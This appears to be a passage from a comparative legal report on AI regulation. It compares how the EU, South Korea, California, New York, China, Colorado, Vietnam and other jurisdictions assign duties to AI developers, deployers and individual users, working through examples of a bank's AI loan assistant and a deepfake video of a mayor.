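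Its workload could grow quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better one. The July 2026 amendments left it unchanged.

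### Frontier duties in South Korea, California and New York

South Korea, California and New York all set the threshold for extra duties at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The EU presumes that this model has systemic risk, but it is well below the threshold in the other three jurisdictions. A model trained on the same data would need more than 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations.

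South Korea places two duties on the developer of a model that meets a compute threshold, represents the state of the art and is capable of widespread, significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Eichen describes both in the ZwillGen article. The developer must manage risks throughout the model's life, with quarterly updates and assessments by a group independent of its development, business and marketing teams. It must also set up a system for responding to safety incidents. It must send the science ministry documentation of both within three months of determining that its model qualifies. A firm further down the chain can take on these duties if it substantially modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks or by building it into a high-impact system.

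Korea's deadlines for reporting incidents are probably not legally binding. Eichen gives 24 hours for a first report, seven days for an initial response report and 15 days for a report on how the developer resolved the incident, drawing on both the presidential decree and the ministry's non-binding guidelines. But Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in the Act or the decree, so the deadlines probably come from the guidelines. A draft notification out for consultation in mid-2026 may close part of this gap.

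These duties may also have applied to nobody when they took effect. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that in January the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover a narrower set of dangers. Both concern "catastrophic risk", which Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars in damage. A loan assistant that discriminated against thousands of applicants would not meet this definition.

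Both states have two levels of duty. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. In New York, the report gives the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts start-ups from most of the paperwork, even though a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

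New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

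According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California's deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone's death is imminent, while New York's is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. This comparison predates the final amendment.

The American laws rely on each large developer's own framework, and enforcement largely means holding the company to what it published. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation and mitigation regardless of what the company has promised. The two approaches differ less in practice, because signatories of the EU code also write their own criteria. The main difference is that the AI Office sees each signatory's full reasoning before release, while American developers choose what to include in their public frameworks.

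### China's duties on service providers

China's 2023 generative AI measures set no compute threshold. They apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, so a company that develops a model without offering it to the public there is outside their scope. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 9 makes providers responsible for their services' output as producers of online content.

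That responsibility continues after launch. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the regulator. These duties concern content much more than dangerous capabilities. They would apply to a small chatbot, but not to a far more powerful model that its developer used only in-house.

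| Law | Which developers have the main duties? | What must they do? | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report incidents and secure the model | "Without undue delay"; the code adds fixed deadlines |
| South Korea | Developers of models at or above 10²⁶ operations that also meet two tests of capability and impact | Manage risks, set up incident response and send documentation to the ministry | 24 hours, probably from guidelines |
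| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish transparency reports; large developers also publish and follow a framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours before the final amendment |
| China, 2023 measures | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | Use lawful training data and control output; some must also pass a security assessment | Prompt action and report on illegal content |

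### Duties on providers of high-risk products

The software firm's duties come from a separate part of the EU Act and begin on 2 December 2027. Article 9 requires the firm to manage risks for as long as the assistant is on the market. It must identify foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, then reduce them and test the result. Under Article 10, the data it uses for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The firm must also check the data for bias that could lead to discrimination.

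Checking for bias may require information that the firm would otherwise have no right to use, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus allows this only where it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The firm must delete the information once it has corrected the bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but the Parliament and Council insisted on the stricter one.

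Other articles cover the assistant's design. It must log events automatically so that an investigator can reconstruct why it recommended refusing a loan. A bank employee must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. The assistant must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The firm cannot easily check how the underlying model learned to handle language about income or family, so it has to rely on its own tests and on what the model developer tells it.

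Before selling the assistant, the firm must carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the product complies, add the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. For a system that assesses credit, the firm does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must monitor how the assistant performs, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents. Article 73 allows 15 days to report most incidents, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

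The Omnibus eased some of this work. Cuatrecasas explains that medium-sized companies slightly above the usual small-business limits can now use simplified technical documents and a quality management system suited to their size. For regulated products, the Commission may also reduce duties that existing safety legislation covers at least as well.

South Korea divides the equivalent work between the developer and the company that offers the service. According to Eichen, the developer's duties include identifying risks in the design and training data, testing the system in varied scenarios, and building in error detection and an emergency stop. The developer must also appoint oversight staff independent of the development team and train the companies that will operate the system. Under the ministry's guidelines, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system also counts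 as a developer, so the software firm would probably have both sets of duties.

However, the Korean guidelines generally treat a system as not high-impact if a person with proper authority genuinely reviews the output and makes the final decision. According to Jie, the government's view in January 2026 was that no domestic service yet qualified as high-impact. In the EU, a system that profiles loan applicants remains high-risk even if a bank employee makes the final decision. The software firm could therefore owe all of the EU's high-risk duties and none of Korea's high-impact duties for the same product.

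### Whom the December 2026 bans bind

Some AI products are illegal in the EU whatever precautions the deployer takes. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Neither ban was in the Commission's original proposal. The Council added the first with "nudifier" apps in mind.

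The bans cover a provider that intends its system to make such material, as with a nudifier app. They also cover the provider of a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. A company would probably be liable if it ignored repeated reports of a simple way around its filter, but probably not if it had good safeguards and one user retrained the system to remove them.

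Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A private individual who does so at home is not a deployer under the Act, so the ban does not apply to them, though national criminal law may. The text refers to AI systems, not models, so it does not directly target a developer that supplies only a model, but it does target one that also runs its own image app. The ban also applies to open-source systems, because the Act's open-source exemption does not extend to prohibited practices.

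### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no leading AI developer in their territory. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India, the UK, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The study counted a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, so France qualified even though Mistral is based there.

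Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for rules on general-purpose AI. They recorded provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. They used an AI model to find and code many of the provisions, then checked each against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

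The search found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions had none. The UK had 12, but none placed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Of the jurisdictions studied, only the EU and South Korea impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers, according to the paper's detailed findings. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were in binding law, and two of those, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's Act, apply to the company that built the model. The abstract's conclusion that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty is therefore slightly too strong. For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding duty on providers.

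The 22% figure measures legal form, which can be a poor guide to how companies behave. Japan had no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also counted each section of a document once, so a long guideline could add more to the total than a short statute with heavy fines. They built their categories partly from the EU Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so fully. These limits don't account for the shortage of duties on developers, which remained when the researchers removed documents that covered only generative AI.

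### Should these countries regulate deployment instead?

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer whose case Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how organisations use AI, because they can neither license nor tax the companies that build the leading models. He argues that even the EU has had trouble, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement, and that the US government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign rules for American developers are therefore likely to meet resistance that earlier technology laws did not face.

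There is also an economic reason to doubt that one country's rules will change a model everywhere. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with EU privacy law and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. With AI, a developer can sell the same model worldwide and write fuller documentation only for the countries that require it. Financial regulators, by contrast, already supervise banks and can ask about a bank's AI loan assistant at the next inspection. In the mapping, 55 provisions were not binding law but had an enforcement body behind them, and 15 of these came from four guidance documents from financial regulators.

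The case for regulating developers is that some dangerous abilities come from training and deployers cannot change them. A regulator can have these abilities tested before release, but it can usually act against a harmful use only after someone has attempted it. Existing sector rules also apply only to certain events. For example, a bank may not have to report a model failure that doesn't cause a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment.

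Developers may also find it harder to comply separately in each market than the documentation argument suggests. Many of the EU code's safeguards change the model itself, and keeping a separate version for each market would be expensive, so a signatory may use the same safeguards everywhere. A smaller country could then benefit from EU rules without enforcing any of its own, but it would have no say in them.

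South Korea has set binding duties for frontier developers even though it has none of its own, but those duties may put little pressure on them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and it applies only after a company ignores a corrective order. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 0.004% of revenue. The EU can threaten much more because its market is so large, so Leicht's argument is more convincing for Kenya or Chile than for the EU.

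Regulating deployment is a sound approach to unfair lending in almost any country, because the bank and its supplier control most of what matters. It helps much less with a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because the attacker may never deal with a local company that the regulator supervises. Governments can still influence developers through what they buy. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires companies that supply generative AI to the government to provide evidence of testing, and requires another check after a major model update. The guideline applies only to companies that want the contract, but it works wherever the developer is based.

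## Duties placed on organisations that deploy AI

When a bank uses an AI loan assistant, deployment rules govern the bank's own conduct: whether it uses the assistant for its intended purpose, who supervises the assistant, and what applicants learn about the assistant's part in a decision.

### Running a high-risk system under Article 26

The EU's main deployer duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act and cover only high-risk systems. For the loan assistant, they begin in December 2027. The bank must follow the software firm's instructions for use, so if those instructions limit the assistant to personal loans, the bank can't use it to decide on mortgages. The bank must also make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If its income records leave out self-employed customers, the bank is at fault for the resulting mistakes even when the model works as designed.

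The software firm must design the assistant so that a person can override it, and the bank must provide that person. Article 26 requires the bank to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Zexun Wang notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) that deployers can still organise their own staff and resources for this work. A large bank might set up a review team, while a small lender might give the job to its only credit manager. An employee who can read the assistant's refusals but has no authority to reverse them would not meet the requirement.

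The bank must monitor the assistant and pass relevant information back to the software firm. If the bank has reason to think that the assistant endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the assistant and tell both the firm and the national authority. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. For banks, complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law satisfies the monitoring duty, and the logs become part of the records they already keep.

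The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help its staff make them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on staff. The retailer that ranked its employees for promotion would have to do this. This duty probably does not cover loan officers who only operate the bank's assistant, because the assistant assesses customers rather than the officers.

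### Training staff under the amended Article 4

Article 4 applies to deployers of any AI system, including an office chatbot that drafts letters. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, suited to employees' knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. Under the new text, nobody has to reach a specific level. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted to abolish the duty on companies, but the Parliament insisted on keeping it in this weaker form.

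According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a company needs to document its training and awareness programmes but does not have to certify each employee's competence. The stricter requirement in Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 4 with a sensible course that some employees barely understood, but it could not assign one of those employees to oversee the loan assistant.

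### Assessing effects on rights before use

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). It also covers any deployer that uses AI for certain financial purposes, which CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) lists as assessing creditworthiness, credit scoring and risk assessment for some kinds of insurance.

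The bank is therefore covered, but a private manufacturer that uses AI to screen job applicants normally is not, even though hiring is a high-risk use and a biased tool could keep many people out of work. CECU criticises the article for this kind of limited scope and for its minimal procedural safeguards.

The bank would describe where the loan assistant fits into its lending process, and how long and how often it intends to use the assistant. It would identify the groups likely to be affected, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories, and the particular harms they might suffer. It would also explain how staff oversee the assistant and what the bank will do if those harms occur, including how customers can complain.

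The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows a deployer to rely on its own earlier assessments in similar cases, or on one by the provider. The deployer must update the information when it goes out of date. Reusing an assessment saves work, but a bank that copies the software firm's assessment could miss the local details that make a deployer's assessment useful. Once the bank has finished its assessment, it sends the results to the national authority, but it does not need the authority's approval to start using the system.

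On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. The AI Office wrote it with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), and the questions follow the order of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

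Deployers need help assessing risks to fundamental rights. FRA (2025) found that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to do this systematically, and that few are aware of the full range of rights involved. A questionnaire can prompt a bank to ask whether its assistant treats immigrants fairly, but the bank still needs someone who knows how to find out.

### High-impact AI in South Korea

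South Korea's AI Basic Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. Shin & Kim (2026) give loan screening as an example. Any operator must check beforehand whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the science minister to confirm.

If the loan assistant is high-impact, the Korean bank needs plans for managing risks and explaining the AI's results, as well as measures to protect users. It must assign people to supervise the AI and keep, for five years, documents showing what it has done. It must also post the main points of these measures at its premises or on its website, with the supervisors' names and contact details, though it may leave out trade secrets. A private bank in the EU sends its rights assessment to an authority but does not have to publish it, so a Korean customer can find out more before applying.

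The Korean impact assessment is voluntary. The main incentive is that government agencies must give priority to products whose makers or operators have done one. That priority is of little use to a bank that sells nothing to the government.

A bank that uses AI in loan decisions might avoid the high-impact duties by keeping a loan officer in charge of those decisions, because the ministry generally exempts systems with genuine human review. The bank would still have to tell customers that its chat assistant runs on generative AI, because that notice is a separate duty.

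### Guidance for deployers in Japan and Singapore

Japan's business guidelines recommend that AI business users do much of what Article 26 requires. A bank, for example, should use AI only for the uses the provider intended, watch for bias in the data and prompts it enters, and avoid entering personal information improperly. Its staff should judge for themselves whether to act on an output, and the bank should be ready to explain its use of AI to the people affected. No regulator can fine a bank merely for ignoring the guidelines.

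Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI recommends allocating responsibility according to how much control each party has. It cites cloud computing, where the hosting company secures the servers and the customer secures what it runs on them. Under this approach, the model developer in the loan example would be responsible for the model, and the bank for how it uses the assistant.

The January 2026 framework for AI agents puts more responsibility on the deployer. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before deploying it, make named people accountable for it, and require human approval for important or irreversible actions. A bank might let its agent read applications and draft replies but require an employee's approval before it transfers money. Under Zexun Wang's reading of the framework, the organisation remains accountable for whatever its agents do. The framework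 also recommends giving staff the information and training to use agents responsibly.

These voluntary precautions suit a bank better than a fixed legal checklist would, because an agent that drafts letters needs different limits from one that moves money. But an unscrupulous online lender has little reason to follow them, and its customers may need the protection more than the bank's do.

### What became of Colorado's 2024 act

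Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. According to WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*, the act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to adopt a risk management policy, assess their systems every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees that did not train AI on their own data would have been exempt from many of these duties.

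Colorado's legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It had passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

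Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) call the removal of the duty of care, the risk assessments and the notices to the attorney general the law's most significant structural change. The law instead requires notices to consumers and gives limited rights to people who receive an unfavourable decision. Discrimination remains illegal under other statutes, but Colorado will not require a bank, for example, to check its AI for discrimination before using it.

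### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision about someone, in areas such as lending, employment and housing. A developer must give deployers documentation on the technology's intended uses, training data and known limitations, tell them about material updates, and keep records for three years. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed the technology for such decisions. A company that supplies a general-purpose model without knowing that someone has built it into a lending tool is not a developer under the law.

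The deployer has more to do. It must post a clear notice that it uses the technology, which can be a link near the place where customers apply. If the decision goes against the customer, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played and what the customer can do next. The customer may then correct wrong personal data, but can't demand corrections to a score or prediction based on that data. The customer may also ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the technology.

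The attorney general's office has been writing detailed rules, which it must adopt by 1 January. It asked for views on how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on a vendor's tool, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). Its October draft partly answered that question by placing a heavier duty on deployers than the statute does. The statute requires the bank to tell a refused applicant where the assistant's data came from only to the extent that the developer has told the bank. The draft rule would require the bank to name each source and would presume that it knows where its vendors got their data. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that deployers with many suppliers cannot trace all of these sources.

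The presumption would be harsh on a bank that asked its supplier and got no answer. Without it, though, a bank might prefer not to ask, since it would have less to disclose if the supplier told it less. Requiring the bank to make a reasonable effort to find out would deal with both problems.

The draft also presumes that an output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and reached a result consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and leaves companies with little reason to pay for human review. However, a company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer examined substantial information independently. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, also in effect from 1 January 2027, by contrast cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A company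 can therefore avoid them by having a qualified employee analyse each output and any other relevant information before deciding.

California's approach, like South Korea's, gives a company a reason to keep a person involved, but it also gives the company a reason to exaggerate that person's role. A loan officer who approves 200 of the assistant's recommendations a day might formally count as a reviewer while hardly reading them. Colorado's approach handles this better because the applicant can still find out what the assistant did.

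### What the bank must do under three regimes

Suppose the assistant assesses applicants' creditworthiness and the bank relies on the result when deciding whether to lend. The entries in the table apply if the assistant is high-impact in South Korea and gets no exemption in the EU for being an older system.

| Stage | EU | South Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Train staff, appoint overseers, assess effects on rights and notify the authority | Check whether the assistant is high-impact; adopt and publish plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users | Post a notice about the technology |
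| During use | Follow the instructions, check input data, monitor the assistant, and suspend it if it endangers people | Manage risks and keep people in charge of supervision | No general duty to monitor |
| What applicants learn | That they are talking to AI, and that a high-risk system plays a part in the decision | That the service uses high-impact and generative AI | That the technology will influence the decision |
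| After a refusal | Explain the assistant's role and the main elements of the decision if asked | Follow the published plan for explaining results | Explain the assistant's role within 30 days; allow corrections and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| Records | Logs for at least six months, kept with other banking records | Safety documents for five years | Compliance records for three years |

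Federal law already requires lenders to send notices to people they refuse, and such a notice also satisfies Colorado's law if it contains everything the state law requires. The Colorado bank could therefore add a few sentences to its existing letter instead of sending a separate notice. Its assistant could be exempt altogether if it only explained loan products, nobody marketed or configured it for lending decisions, and its terms of use prohibited that use.

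Suppose the assistant underestimates the income of people with several part-time jobs. In the EU, the bank should notice this while preparing its rights assessment or monitoring the results, and stop using the assistant if the danger is serious. In Colorado, a refused applicant could ask for a human review and might get the loan. But that person would have no way of knowing that thousands of others had the same problem, and the bank would have no duty under the new law to look for a pattern.

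The Colorado law is better for an applicant whose file contains an ordinary mistake, because it sets a deadline for the explanation and provides a way to correct the data. If the bank has the necessary skill and data, the EU rules are better for finding faults that affect a whole group.

### Can a deployer control a system it did not build?

Zexun Wang argues that deployers should have the final say over what AI does inside their organisations, because a deployer knows its customers, contracts and local rules, and is responsible when something goes wrong. Wang warns that putting the developer in charge would create "authority without consequence". The paper promotes a control scheme that Wang has proposed for deployers, so Wang has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about local knowledge does not depend on the scheme.

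The main objection to placing duties on deployers is that they cannot inspect or repair the model. A bank, for example, might use an assistant that a software firm built on another company's model. The bank can monitor what the assistant recommends, but it may be unable to tell whether a strange result comes from the model, the software firm's instructions or its own data. Even if the bank finds the cause, only the software firm or the model developer may be able to correct it.

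Monitoring has a statistical limit too. Suppose the assistant leads a lender to approve 60% of applicants from one group but only 55% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard test, the lender needs roughly this many applicants from each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. A small lender with 300 applicants a year from the smaller group would need about five years of data. A software firm that sold the same assistant to 20 such lenders and could combine their results would need about three months. A small deployer could therefore follow Article 26 diligently for years without finding the problem.

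A deployer can be responsible for choosing an AI product even if it cannot repair it. Before signing a contract, a bank that wants an AI assistant for lending can try several on past applications, ask each supplier for evidence of testing, and reject any supplier that refuses. It can also decide not to use AI for lending. Passengers similarly expect airlines to choose safe engines, and to ground an aircraft when a warning light comes on, even though airlines do not build the engines.

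This is a good reply for a large bank that is choosing among several suppliers. It is much weaker for a small lender if every assistant on the market uses one of a few models, or if suppliers will not say how they tested their products. Switching an assistant off also becomes harder with time. A bank that has dismissed most of its loan officers cannot easily do so, even when Article 26 requires it.

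A deployer can fairly be held responsible for its choice of system, its own data, the quality of its human review and its treatment of people who complain. If it were also solely responsible for hidden defects in the model, every bank using the model would have to look for the same defects separately. Wang also accepts a similar limit on deployers' responsibility, and would leave developers with strong authority over whether their most capable models are safe to release.

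## Duties placed on individual users

The EU AI Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI privately, and Shin & Kim note that South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes users from its scope. In Vietnam, a customer who asks a bank's AI loan assistant about a mortgage may have to follow set procedures and tell the bank if something goes wrong.

### What Asian rules ask of individuals

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has the most detailed duties for individuals. The government's news portal, VGP, gives the full text in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the law, a user is anyone who interacts directly with an AI system or uses its output. People who use AI privately are not deployers, but they are still users, so these duties apply to them.

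The duties depend on the system's risk. Users of a high-risk system must follow its operating procedures and safety measures, not change its features without permission, and promptly tell the deployer about incidents. Users of a medium-risk system must comply with the rules on notices and labels. A system is medium-risk if it could confuse people about whether they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. Users of a low-risk system only have to use it lawfully, and are "personally responsible before the law" for what they do. Users of any system must also record and report serious incidents. Breaking the law can lead to administrative sanctions, prosecution or a claim for damages.

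A customer can easily avoid tampering with the loan assistant. Reporting incidents is harder, because someone who gets a wrong estimate of how much they can borrow may never discover the mistake. The law lets the government adjust reporting duties to the severity of an incident, so the detailed rules could require less of a customer than of a bank.

China's 2023 generative AI measures mostly bind service providers, but the content rules in Article 4 also apply to users. For example, users must not generate content that promotes terrorism or incites subversion. Providers do much of the enforcement. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal use must act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account, and report the matter to the authorities.

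Article 8 of Japan's AI Promotion Act says that citizens should try to deepen their understanding of AI and cooperate with government measures. This wording is weaker than the "must cooperate" that applies to businesses. Hong Kong's guideline advises service users to use generative AI lawfully and to judge its output for themselves. Malaysia's 2024 national guidelines on AI governance and ethics also advise end users on responsible use.

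| Instrument | What it asks of individuals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No deployer duties for private use | No duty |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Nothing of users | No duty |
| Vietnam's AI law | Follow procedures for high-risk systems, comply with labelling rules, report serious incidents | Enforceable |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Do not generate prohibited content | Enforceable, mainly through other laws and the provider's own action |
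| China's 2025 labelling measures | Declare and label AI-made content when posting it; do not maliciously remove labels | Enforceable through other laws |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Try to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures | Statutory, but without penalties |
| Japan's 2025 Headquarters guideline | Use AI appropriately | Advisory |
| Hong Kong's generative AI guideline | Use AI lawfully and judge its output independently | Advisory |
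| Malaysia's AI guidelines | Use AI responsibly | Advisory |

### One fake video under three laws

Suppose someone uses a phone app to make a realistic video of a town's mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, and posts it on a video platform. The EU, China and South Korea all have rules on labelling such a video, but they assign that duty to different parties.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of an app that generates video to mark each video in a form that software can detect. If the video is a deepfake, the deployer must disclose this no later than when people first see it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. The deployer therefore can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

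Whether anyone has this second duty depends on why the person made the video. A campaign consultant who made it for a client would be a deployer. An influencer who regularly earns money from such videos would probably be one too, because the Commission treats regular economic benefit as a sign of professional activity. A resident who made it at home as a protest would have no duty to label it, because the guidelines exclude deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media. The draft guidelines were stricter, and Conventus Law read them as denying the exemption to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise policy.

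This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. The resident's video could frighten as many people as the consultant's, and viewers would see no warning on the video or the post unless somebody added one voluntarily. A platform that only distributes the video is not a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI-made content, and other EU law may require more of them. Slaughter and May also warn that if somebody removes the provider's mark and spreads the video, it may be unclear who is liable under the Act, even if the marking was robust.

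China's labelling rules involve more parties. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require the app to put a visible label on the opening screen or around the playback area, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the service and the content. The user who made the content may ask for a copy without the visible label. The app may supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, but it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

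Anyone who posts an AI-generated video, including a private individual, must declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform then checks the file for a hidden label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the poster has declared the video, the notice says that the video may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI-generated content.

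A resident who removed both labels and lied when posting would break the Chinese rules, and the platform might still catch the video. These rules protect viewers better than the EU's do, but they make it harder for people with good reason to stay anonymous. A satirist who wants an unlabelled copy leaves a record with the app, and the authorities have an additional ground for pursuing someone whose post they dislike. The labelling measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

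In South Korea, the business that offers the app must label its AI output. An invisible watermark is enough for most output, but according to Shin & Kim, a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. A business that fails to label a deepfake faces a corrective order. The resident has no duty under the Act. The consultant probably has none either, since someone who only uses an app to make a video is a user of AI, not a supplier.

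| Party | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offering the app | Machine-readable mark | Visible and hidden labels; may omit the visible one at the user's request | Label that people can clearly recognise |
| Resident who posts the video privately | None | Declare and label it | None |
| Consultant who posts it for a client | Visible disclosure | Declare and label it | Probably none |
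| Platform that only distributes it | None under the AI Act; voluntary measures encouraged | Check the file and label the post | None under the AI Basic Act |

The Korean rule has an advantage for ordinary posts, because someone who shares a video without much thought will probably leave the app's visible label in place, whereas an EU viewer might see no label. But someone who wants to deceive can crop the label out, and the Korean Act places no duty on the poster or the platform in that case.

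### Duties from employers and universities

Many people who have no duties under AI law still have duties under an employment contract or a university's rules on AI use. A journalist who makes an unlabelled deepfake at work does not answer to the regulator for it, because the newspaper is the deployer. But to meet its own duties, the newspaper can tell staff which tools to use and what to check, and discipline those who ignore the instructions.

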